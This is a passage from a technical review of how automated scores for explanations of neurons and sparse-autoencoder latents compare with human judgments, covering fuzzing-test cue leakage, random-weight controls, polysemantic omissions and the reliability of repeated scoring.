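The test's main limitation is that both the examples and the new images come from the extremes of a unit's activation, so it would not show whether a unit that responds strongly to dogs also responds moderately to cars.

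### Captions for a language model

The machine interpretability score can't assess a written explanation. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted OpenAI's simulation procedure to latents from image models. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model described the textures, shapes and colors in each patch. Gemma, a Google language model, read the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and wrote an explanation. It then predicted the activation on every patch of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, from their captions alone. The simulation score was computed over patches.

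A latent may also score low because the captions leave out whatever it responds to. Still, the captions carry useful information, since shuffling them at random lowered the average score for one dictionary from 0.35 to −0.01.

As a check on the automated results, 16 people explained two latents and predicted their activations on a scale from 0 to 2, using the images themselves. Most identified the same concepts as Gemma, "branches" for one latent and "water" for the other. Gemma's accuracy in predicting the activations for each image correlated with the participants' accuracy at 0.62 over 14 images, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

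This correlation shows that Gemma and people tended to do well on the same images. It can't show whether the automated score ranks latents as people would, because there are only two latents and any two points lie on a straight line. Both Gemma and the participants did better on "water" than on "branches", so some of the 0.62 may reflect the difference between the two latents rather than differences between individual images.

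The latent was inactive on every patch of six of the survey's 20 images. A Pearson correlation is undefined when the true values are all the same, so Chiaburu and colleagues left these six out and analyzed them separately. The reason is sound, but a false alarm would show up on these images. Gemma recognized four of the six as inactive, and seven of the 16 participants did better. Computing one correlation over all of a latent's patches, as the researchers do in their main procedure, would keep such images in.

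Gemma's scores were higher than the participants' average on both latents:

| Latent | Gemma | Participants' average | Standard deviation among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| "Water" | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the automated procedure outperforms people. It probably did outperform the average participant on these two latents and these images, since the gaps are three to four standard errors. But a procedure that outperformed people on only half of all latents would still do so on both of two randomly chosen latents a quarter of the time. Most participants had also found the right concept and lost points mainly on predicting activations, so their lower scores are weak evidence that they understood the latents less well.

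If all 16 participants worked on both latents, the survey collected 32 sets of answers. Giving each participant two latents that no one else saw would have covered 32 latents with the same effort. The human scores would have been noisier, but the researchers could have estimated a correlation across latents. For a correlation of 0.62, the 95% confidence interval over 32 latents runs from 0.35 to 0.80.

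### Paying people to do the simulator's job

Unlike OpenAI's labelers, the raters in *Beyond Top Activations* don't see the neuron's activations. They are Mechanical Turk workers who see an explanation and 15 images, and select the images that contain the concept described. The explanation's score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations over a whole dataset, so it reflects weak activations as well as images that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.

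Labeling every image would be very expensive. At 0.4 cents per answer, three answers for each of 50,000 images would cost $600 for a single explanation. A small random sample wouldn't work either, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 images has an 84 percent chance of including none of them.

The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text, to choose the images. In their model-guided sampling, the chance of drawing image x is

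q(x) = 0.8 × g(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

where p(x) is the same for every image. The other term, g(x), is proportional to the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, with both measured relative to their averages. Each answer is then weighted by p(x)/q(x), so an image that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. This gives the same accuracy with about 13 times fewer images.

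The raters also made mistakes, on about 23 percent of their answers. If all raters err independently at this rate, the odds that a concept is present are

odds = prior odds × (0.77 / 0.23)^(yes answers − no answers)

If the prior probability is 5 percent, three yes answers raise it to 66 percent, while two yes answers and one no raise it to only 15 percent. A majority vote would treat both cases as a definite yes. The researchers also tried letting the error rate vary between images and concepts, but this worked slightly worse. Neither version would correct a mistake that most raters share, such as misreading an ambiguous explanation.

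With both techniques, a study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations cost $2,160. Without them, equally accurate results would have cost about $90,000.

### SigLIP with and without the raters

The prior probability can also come from SigLIP, which estimates it for each image, and the researchers prefer this version. SigLIP's estimate can then outweigh a majority of the raters. If the estimate is 90 percent and only one of three raters says yes, the result is still 73 percent. The combined score may well be more accurate, but it isn't an independent human check on SigLIP.

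The researchers measured accuracy on ten neurons whose explanations matched labels already in the dataset. SigLIP alone had an error about 15 percent higher than the method that combined it with human answers. Raters alone would need about 800 answers per explanation to match SigLIP's accuracy, and the large study collected only 540. SigLIP alone was therefore probably closer to the correct labels in that study than the raters alone. However, the ten neurons had fairly unambiguous explanations, and SigLIP may do worse on vaguer or less familiar concepts.

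The large study compared five methods for explaining neurons. These are the average scores for one of its two models, a vision transformer, with 100 neurons behind each human score:

| Explanation method | SigLIP alone | Raters alone | Raters with SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
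| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

When SigLIP supplies the prior, the methods rank in exactly the same order as with SigLIP alone. Using the raters' judgments alone, the Spearman correlation with SigLIP's ranking falls to 0.60. For the other model, ResNet-50, the correlation is 0.90 with or without the prior.

The prior also matters for the study's main conclusion, that Linear Explanations is the best method. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect in the table is 0.088 with SigLIP's prior but only 0.008 with raters alone, which is well within sampling error (p = 0.43). Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its explanations, so a score based on SigLIP could favor it. Noise in the human answers could also have hidden a real lead. On ResNet-50, raters alone put it ahead by 0.024 (p = 0.06). The human data are compatible with SigLIP's ranking but support it less strongly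 than the combined scores suggest.

Even a study this large would benefit from better raters. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters beyond what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the ten neurons with known labels, kappa was 0.40 for the Mechanical Turk raters and 0.77 for three of the researchers. In the large study it was only 0.19 for one model and 0.27 for the other, although some of that disagreement came from explanations too vague to apply.

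### What would carry over to text

DreamSim's success probably won't carry over directly to text. Images that activate the same unit often look alike overall, but passages that activate the same latent may share only one word, or a word in a particular context. Paulo and Belrose's example embedding score, a close counterpart for text, needed training on marked passages before it agreed well with people.

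Model-guided sampling would need a change for sparse latents, such as reserving a fixed share of the sample for passages that fit the explanation but leave the latent inactive. Raters need these passages to tell when an explanation is too broad, but would otherwise hardly ever see them. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, always at the same strength. Relative to its average, its activation is then about 10,000 times larger on an active passage than on an inactive one. If two passages fit the explanation equally well, the guided part of the sampling would be 10,000 times more likely to draw the active one.

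Raters need longer to judge text passages than images, but the cost is manageable. The Mechanical Turk raters needed about 15 seconds for 15 images. A 32-token passage is about 24 words and takes around six seconds to read, so an intruder item with five passages takes at least half a minute. Even at a full minute per item, collecting 30 answers for each of 767 latents would take about 380 hours and cost roughly $4,600 at the $12 an hour that the image raters earned.

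Answer quality is a bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues thought judging explanations of GPT-2 neurons was too difficult for crowdworkers, and even on images these raters were wrong almost a quarter of the time. If the error rate on text were 35 percent, each net yes would multiply the odds by 1.9 instead of 3.3, and reaching the same confidence would take about 3.5 times as many answers. At that rate, a few trained readers might be cheaper than a large crowd.

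The prediction test would transfer most easily. Researchers could use a language model to score every latent in a dictionary, choose latents nobody has looked at with high, middling and low scores, and predict human accuracy for each group before measuring it. The middling group matters because most decisions between latents or dictionaries depend on differences in that range, and Zimmermann and colleagues made advance predictions only for the extremes.

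## High scores that do not show a good explanation

An explanation can score highly because the test items give away the answer, or because the latent responds to a single word, which is easy to predict even in a network that has learned nothing. It can also score highly while covering only part of what the latent responds to. Researchers who score thousands of latents usually keep the highest-scoring explanations and assume that a person would approve of them. The studies of these problems, from 2025 and 2026, used almost no human raters, so we have to infer how a person would have judged each explanation.

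### Fuzzing items that give away the answer

In a fuzzing test, the scorer should need the explanation to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for rules that get the answers right without using the explanation or the text. It used 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for a GPT-2 small dictionary, covering 500 random latents. Answering "yes" whenever the center token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that did the scoring averaged 0.838.

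A marked center token usually identifies an activating example because of how Neuronpedia cuts and marks its examples. Each activating example is a window of 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak is the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them. The software marks every token with at least 0.3 times the highest activation in the window, which nearly always includes the ninth. In non-activating examples it marks random positions, but it restarts its random number generator from the same point each time, so the marks land in the same places in every such example and almost never on the center.

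The number of marks is also a cue to whether an example is activating. Each non-activating example gets a number of marks equal to the average number of active tokens in activating examples, rounded up. Activating examples get fewer because their weakly active tokens fall below the 0.3 threshold and are not marked. Non-activating examples have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating examples. A rule that uses only the number of marks reaches 0.969.

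These invented items show both rules at work:

| Example | Marked positions (of 17) | Correct answer | "Yes" if position 9 is marked | "Yes" unless there are four marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activating | 9, 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activating, peak off center | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-activating | 2, 6, 11, 15 | No | No | No |
| Non-activating | 2, 6, 11, 15 | No | No | No |

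Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and inferred which version had run. The positions of the marks in non-activating examples depend on that inference. If the software had chosen new random positions for each example, about 21 percent of non-activating examples would have a marked center (3.6 of 17 tokens), and the center rule's accuracy would fall to 0.880. The rule would then beat the stored scorer on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The mark-count result is more secure because it doesn't depend on positions.

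EleutherAI's Delphi library has a different version of the problem. It no longer centers its windows by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in non-activating examples. That token is marked in only 4.3 percent of activating examples, so a rule that answers "yes" whenever it is unmarked scores 0.978 without using the explanation. Chen also found that the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent, a smaller version of the weakness in Google DeepMind's test with Gemini Flash. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so rules based on marks don't apply to it.

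### Recognizing the top excerpts

OpenAI's simulation data have a similar weakness. For each neuron, the released file lists the five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it never saw the order of the excerpts. But the result shows that a simulator can reach this correlation by separating top-activating excerpts from random ones, without locating the active tokens within an excerpt.

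Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on only in its top excerpts. If it is active on a share p of all tokens, and top excerpts make up half of the text, the rule's correlation is

r = √(p / (1 − p))

With six active tokens out of 64 in each top excerpt, p is 4.7 percent and r is 0.22.

A simulator can earn the same kind of credit by recognizing which excerpts are on topic. Chen splits the simulation score into two parts:

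r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpt averages. The first term is credit for finding the active tokens in an excerpt, and the second is credit for identifying which excerpts are more active.

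For the invented football latent, the second term makes up half of the broad explanation's score of 0.55 but only 18 percent of the narrow explanation's score of 0.94. A person would probably give much less credit for getting the topic right.

The split also matters when comparing simulators. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, to simulate the 400 neurons from GPT-4's explanations. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from the second term, so Jev's advantage was mostly in recognizing the right excerpts.

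### Whether scorers use the cues

For the first 50 latents, Chen found 16 items per scorer on which the center rule gives the wrong answer. The three language models got 14, 14 and 15 of them right, so they rarely followed the center rule, though 16 items is a small sample. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. They did better on latents where the mark-count rule also did well, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.3, but this could be because sharply defined latents are easier for both the models and the rule.

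The latents' ranking by score stayed largely the same without the position cue. Chen had Jev simulate 49 latents on Neuronpedia's stored examples and again on 64-token windows of ordinary text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.732, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.87, so they would rank a random pair of latents the same way about 77 percent of the time. Chen estimates that noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to around 0.9, so some of the changes in rank were probably real.

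Jev's average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, with lower scores for 44 of the 49 latents. The windows also differed in length and in the mix of active and inactive text, so the missing cue may not explain the whole drop. Still, keeping every explanation that scores above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.8, looks riskier than keeping the top-scoring tenth, because a researcher who uses the cutoff may keep far too many.

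The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored examples of 360 latents to predict which tokens are active. It scored 0.526 on new latents when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. Some of that 0.438 may come from learning which kinds of words tend to activate latents, but a score from such a model would still be weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

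### Giving the scorer another latent's explanation

Chen recommends publishing two comparisons with every score. One is the best score any rule can get without the explanation. The other is the shuffled-explanation control, in which the scorer sees the same items with explanations from other latents. If shuffling hardly changes the score, the score came from the items or the scorer's general knowledge.

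On the windows of ordinary text, Jev's average score fell from 0.331 with the right explanations to 0.013 with shuffled ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The best rule based on a single position for all latents scored 0.015, so both models were using the explanations.

However, this control is easy to pass because most explanations of other latents are far from correct for the one being tested. For the latent that responds to "stop" after "don't", the explanation "the word stop" would easily outscore "text about American football", but it would still be too broad. A harder control would use a slightly wrong explanation, such as the same explanation with its context removed or changed.

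Chen's paper is a single-author preprint. Its results for stored runs rest on rebuilt marks, which Neuronpedia could check. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev. The paper presents Jev only as proof that a scorer can pass these tests. TypeSafe AI doesn't disclose Jev's training data, which could include OpenAI's neuron data, public since 2023. Chen computed the ordinary-text windows' activations for this study, so Jev can't have seen them in training.

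The study had no human participants, but its shuffled control would also be useful in human studies. People who judge hundreds of items could learn that the center matters. If they still beat chance when given another latent's explanation, some of their agreement with a language model on the same items would come from using the center as a cue.

### Dictionaries for models with random weights

A score can also depend on the explanation without showing anything about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia transformers, which are language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version used the weights that each model had before training. Two others had random weights with the same mean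 and variance as the trained ones, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each dictionary and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The score was the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap across layers. The random versions of the smallest model did relatively worse. Heap and colleagues plot these scores but don't list averages. With 100 latents per dictionary, they could easily have missed a gap of 0.04 at any one layer.

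In a fourth version, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. Scores fell to near chance, so the fuzzing test doesn't give high scores to everything. They based their tests on Delphi, so their items may have contained mark cues like those Chen found. If so, Llama wasn't exploiting them, or it would have scored well on this version too.

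The other random versions can produce good latents because they still turn the same token into similar numbers each time. A dictionary can learn a latent for that token even though the network does nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues print nine example latents from random versions of the largest model, and in each one the same word or fragment is active in all three top examples. One latent responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

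To measure how far latents depend on single tokens, they computed the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token v in its top examples. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. (The base of the logarithm only changes the scale.) Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but latents from the random versions mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that combined high entropy with high scores. The difference that the average score had missed was therefore visible in a simple count of tokens.

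This result could mean that the score is flawed, since it doesn't distinguish a trained model from a random one, or that it rates the latents correctly. People would probably find the "Stark" latent easy in the intruder test, as they would the single-token latents in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, so a low score would have been a mistake.

The second reading is more convincing for the latents than for their explanations. The explanation generated for the "Stark" latent was "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", and the one for a latent that responds to the fragment "lat" was "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". A person would reject both. Heap and colleagues don't list scores for these two, but if the incorrectly marked tokens are chosen at random, as on Neuronpedia, knowing only that the latent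 responds to nouns is enough to choose "Stark" over "the" or "of".

Nobody has given people the intruder test on these latents. Bricken and colleagues' rater did prefer the trained model's latents, but on a rubric that covered more than activations. If people did as well on the intruder test with latents from random models as with latents from trained ones, the fuzzing score would be a fair measure of interpretability but not of learning. If they did worse with the random models' latents, the score would be too generous.

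Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted what the dictionary could learn. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents per dictionary and scored the explanations by detection, on equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The restricted dictionary averaged 0.88, and an ordinary one of the same design averaged 0.90.

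That restriction required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still leaves up to 36 percent of its squared length free to change (1 − 0.8²). Training could also adjust when each latent was active. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder, the part that determines which text activates a latent, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore does detect a dictionary whose activation patterns are mostly random. They also found that many of the top-scoring latents from the restricted dictionaries had abstract meanings, such as measurements or words for kindness. They chose those latents by their scores and report no human ratings, so this doesn't test whether people agree with the scores.

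### Explanations that leave out a meaning

An explanation can score well even if it describes only one of a latent's several meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random test sample will probably contain neither. A scorer given the explanation "Socrates" then predicts "inactive" every time and gets a perfect score.

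Adding activating passages helps only if they include the meaning that the explanation omits. Suppose a detection test has 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, and the scorer applies the explanation "Socrates" without error. If half of the activating passages are about Los Angeles instead, accuracy is 75 percent. If the latent responds only weakly to Los Angeles and ten of the activating passages are about it, accuracy is 95 percent. If the test uses only the strongest activations, Los Angeles may not appear, and the explanation scores 100 percent. A person rating the explanation on the same passages would also approve of it. Huang and colleagues' audit found omissions of this kind in OpenAI's best-scoring explanations.

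Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, tried to recover the missing meanings by writing five descriptions per neuron or latent. For each one, they collected 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of its activations and used a small language model to sort them into five groups by similarity. Gemini 1.5 Pro then described each group from the 20 passages with the highest activations. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

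To test a description, they generate text about the concept and compute the probability that it activates the neuron more than ordinary text does. These are the averages for GPT-2 XL neurons:

| Description | Probability |
|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's single explanation | 0.64 |
| Best of five taken from other neurons | 0.65 |
| Average of five taken from other neurons | 0.52 |

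OpenAI's explanations do about as well as a typical PRISM description, so an explanation can pass this test while leaving out other things that activate the neuron. The best score among PRISM's five descriptions is harder to interpret, because even descriptions taken from other neurons reach 0.65 when only the best one counts. PRISM still beats that baseline by a substantial 0.20.

The method showed no such advantage on sparse autoencoder latents. The best of five descriptions scored 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.54 for Gemma, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for the single descriptions from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method. The latents may have had fewer meanings for a single description to miss, but all four scores are so close to chance that the test may work poorly for latents.

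One of the researchers looked at six neurons or latents without seeing Gemini's descriptions, described each of the five groups of passages, and rated from 0 to 1 how far the groups shared a meaning. Kopf and colleagues report that these ratings correlated highly with their automated measure, the average similarity of Gemini's five descriptions, but they give no coefficient in their discussion of the result. Even a correlation of 0.9 over six items would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.99. The researcher also worked with groups that the method had already formed, so this check couldn't show whether someone starting from the passages would have found the same meanings.

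Zhang and Wang instead changed the scoring task. Their judge reads an explanation and three passages, on which the latent has low, medium and high activation, and ranks the passages by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. They tested the method on 80 artificial latents, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one that swapped medium and high activation. The ranking task scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 latents, and predicting activation on a scale did so for 67. Yes-or-no tasks like fuzzing did so for at most 22, because both explanations agree on which passages are active.

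Zhang and Wang then applied the task to more than 600 dictionaries and compared latents by dominance, the average share of a dictionary's total activation that a latent contributes. The judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. They conclude that the latents that matter most are more likely to have hidden extra meanings.

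The difference is small, and 35 percent of dictionaries don't show it. A low ranking score can also have other causes. A latent that responds only to "Stark", but more strongly in some sentences than others, would get a low score even though a person would say it has one meaning. The main results include no human ratings that could separate such latents from those with several meanings.

Dominance can still affect a comparison between designs. In Zhang and Wang's results, TopK dictionaries lead JumpReLU dictionaries by about 5 points when averaged over all four quarters, but by only half a point among the most dominant latents. The JumpReLU dictionaries also had settings that may have produced more active latents per token, so the difference may not be due to the designs alone. Still, as with the very frequent latents in *Jumping Ahead*, an average over all latents may not match the impression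 of someone who reads the active ones.

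## Repeating the measurement and ranking latents and dictionaries

Researchers who use scores to choose latents or compare dictionaries assume that a second measurement would give similar results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested this by rescoring latents with different text, examples, explainers and wording. The scores of individual latents often changed so much that one measurement barely predicted the next. Nobody rated these latents by hand, so the study tests reliability and can't show whether the scores are valid. However, scores that vary this much between measurements can't agree closely with human judgments.

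### One change at a time

The researchers used dictionaries for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment. The main dictionaries were BatchTopK, a relative of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens. Gemini Flash scored every explanation and wrote most of them. Each experiment changed one thing:

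- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (mixed text, also used to train the dictionaries), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each.
- **Draw.** Five times over, the researchers picked ten passages at random from each latent's 100 top-activating passages and generated a new explanation.
- **Explainer.** GPT-4o mini wrote explanations from the same passages as Gemini Flash.
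- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times.

The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced purity to measure whether a latent's strong activations are exclusive to the concept in its explanation. A language model rates natural passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and the passages rated 1 are dropped. The rest are put in order of activation. Purity is the average precision of that order:

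AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of passages above the j-th activation threshold that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages that lie above it. If the concept appears in the first, second and fourth of five passages ranked by activation, the precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92. If it appears in the last three, purity is 0.48. Puri and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its purity.

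### How well the scores repeated

The intraclass correlation compares the stable differences between latents with the changes in each latent's own score:

ICC = σ²(between latents) / [σ²(between latents) + σ²(within latents)]

Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more good and one below 0.50 poor. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia, followed by the ICC for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
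|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation or changing the explainer made fairly little difference to detection scores, but drawing new passages changed them almost completely. The rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general text. Disagreement between corpora is less worrying when they contain different kinds of text, because a latent for legal language could reasonably score well on one kind and badly on another.

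The researchers also compared lists of the highest-scoring latents using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For two random lists of k latents out of N, the index is about k/(2N − k). The lift is the observed index divided by this chance value. With lists of ten from 250 latents, the chance value is 0.020. One shared latent gives an index of 1/19 and a lift of 2.6, and identical lists give a lift of 49.

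The top-ten lists from different draws had lifts of 0.82 and 0.97 for simulation, 2.09 and 0.99 for detection, and 1.68 and 2.22 for purity. A lift of 0.82 means the ten pairs of lists shared about three latents in total. Fuzzing had higher lifts, at 6.19 and 4.52, but its lists still shared only about two latents in ten.

Detection's average on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 over the five draws, so the averages alone would not have revealed a problem. Simulation's average varied far more, from −0.124 to 0.522. Changes in the explanations account for little of this. For one Pythia latent, the explanation began "Algebraic equations, variable assignments" in four of the five draws and was very similar in the other. The latent's simulation score still ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.650 every time.

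### Why the draws disagreed

If each latent's passages were drawn independently, an average over 239 latents would vary little between draws, with a standard error of about 0.02. The simulation averages moved by over 0.6. Both models also had their highest average on the third draw (0.522 for Pythia and 0.459 for Apertus) and their lowest on the fifth (−0.124 and −0.128), so something must have changed for all the latents at once. Each draw may have picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100, much as Neuronpedia's software put its random marks in the same places.

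This shared shift also explains the negative ICCs. For draws, the researchers used a version of the ICC that counts any change in the overall average as noise. They take the negative values to mean that the rankings were less consistent than chance. But if every draw included the same latents, rankings with no consistency would have given about −0.10 on Pythia and −0.08 on Apertus. With the shift removed, the reported figures imply an ICC of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so the rankings agreed slightly, but far too little to be useful.

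Much of the remaining unreliability probably came from the small number of test passages. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but the instruction in its printed prompt is to give one number per text. If the scorer followed that prompt on 20 passages, each score is a correlation over 20 points. Even if the true correlation were zero for every latent, such scores would have a standard deviation of 0.23, or 0.33 with ten passages. The observed standard deviations within a draw were between 0.21 and 0.35, so chance alone could have produced most of the spread.

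Detection used ten active passages and ten random ones, with a yes-or-no answer for each, so a single answer changes a latent's score by 0.05. The standard deviation of the scores within a draw was 0.05 to 0.06 on both models, so a typical latent was only about one answer away from the average.

Many latents were also active on too few passages. In the corpus experiment, 258 Pythia latents were active at least once in the Pile passages, but only 143 were active on ten or more. For the other 115, a pool of 100 top passages would consist mostly of text on which the latent is inactive, and chance would largely determine whether ten random passages from the pool included any real activation. The experiment on draws included 239 Pythia latents, so it must have had many with this problem unless it used smaller pools for them.

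A longer test would be more reliable. If R is the reliability of a test, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of one that is m times as long:

R(m) = m × R / [1 + (m − 1) × R]

*Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives the Spearman-Brown formula for doubling a test's length and concludes that more discriminating items make a test more reliable. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the formula to language models' benchmark answers. On one benchmark, the two halves of a set of trials correlated at 0.73 on average, which implies a reliability of 0.84 for the full set. Paulo and colleagues' standard detection test has 200 passages, ten times as many as the test here. If the passages are the only source of noise, the formula predicts that using 200 would raise detection's ICC across draws from 0.178 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.071 to 0.43 on Apertus.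 For 14 passages, the number SAEBench uses, it predicts an ICC of only 0.13 on Pythia.

A narrow range of true scores also lowers the ICC, even if the measurement is no noisier. *Uncertainty in Test Score Data and Classically Defined Reliability of Tests* (2015) describes the same effect in exams, where the reliability of a repeated test can depend on how alike the examinees are. With noise of 0.10, the ICC is 0.69 when the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and 0.20 when their standard deviation is 0.05. Van der Ben and colleagues chose latents at random, so there is no reason to think the latents were unusually alike, but the tests may have compressed the differences between them.

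Fuzzing is the clearest case. Its averages were all between 0.51 and 0.57, and chance is 0.50, so the scorer was close to guessing on most latents. The paper concludes that fuzzing should not be used on its own. That seems right for this version of the task, but these results are weak evidence about versions on which scorers do well.

The higher ICCs for explainers and paraphrases may be inflated, because the paraphrase experiment reused the same test passages and the explainer experiment appears to have done so too. A latent with easy passages would then score high each time, and this luck would raise the ICC as if it were a stable difference between latents. Even with an ICC of 0.747 on Pythia, the two explainers' top-ten lists for detection shared only about one latent, a lift of 2.56. Scores that move in steps of 0.05 leave many latents tied, so small changes in score can replace most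 of a short list.

### Higher stability in other studies

Other pipelines have given more stable rankings. Chen's correlation of 0.732 between scores on two kinds of passages is the closest comparison to the experiment on draws, since the passages changed there too. In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 agreed closely over 128 latents per dictionary, but that comparison changed the judge, so it is more like the explainer experiment.

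The correlations with human judgments also set a minimum for each score's reliability. Noise limits agreement, so a score's reliability must be at least the square of its correlation with human judgments, provided that the errors in the two are independent. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, this minimum is 0.35 for detection and 0.48 for fuzzing. In the new results, the 20-passage detection score has a reliability of 0.178, so by the same rule it could not correlate with human judgments above 0.42, even if those judgments had no noise.

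The low ICCs therefore suggest that short tests on top passages can give unstable scores, but they don't show that every automated score is this unstable. High ICCs would not have established much about agreement with people, either. An explanation's word count, for example, is perfectly repeatable but a poor guide to whether the explanation is right.

The study also kept the scorer fixed, so it can't show how much a different one would change the results. Puri and colleagues give some idea of this for passage ratings. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79 percent of those it rated 2, but on only 45 percent of those it rated 1. Purity leaves out passages rated 1, so it is probably less sensitive to the choice of scorer.

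### Finding the latents that people would choose

Suppose a score repeats well and correlates with human judgments at r. A researcher keeps the top tenth of latents by score and hopes that these are the ones people would rank highest. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the share of people's top tenth that the researcher finds is

share = 10 × P(X > 1.28 and Y > 1.28)

where X and Y are standard normal variables with correlation r, and 1.28 is the value that a tenth of a normal distribution exceeds. The table gives this share for correlations between those found for detection and for Claude's intruder scores. It also shows how people would judge the latents that the researcher keeps.

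| Correlation with people | Share of people's top tenth found | Average human score of kept latents, in standard deviations above the mean | Kept latents that people score below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32% | 0.88 | 16% |
| 0.59 | 38% | 1.04 | 11% |
| 0.69 | 46% | 1.21 | 6% |
| 0.84 | 61% | 1.47 | under 1% |

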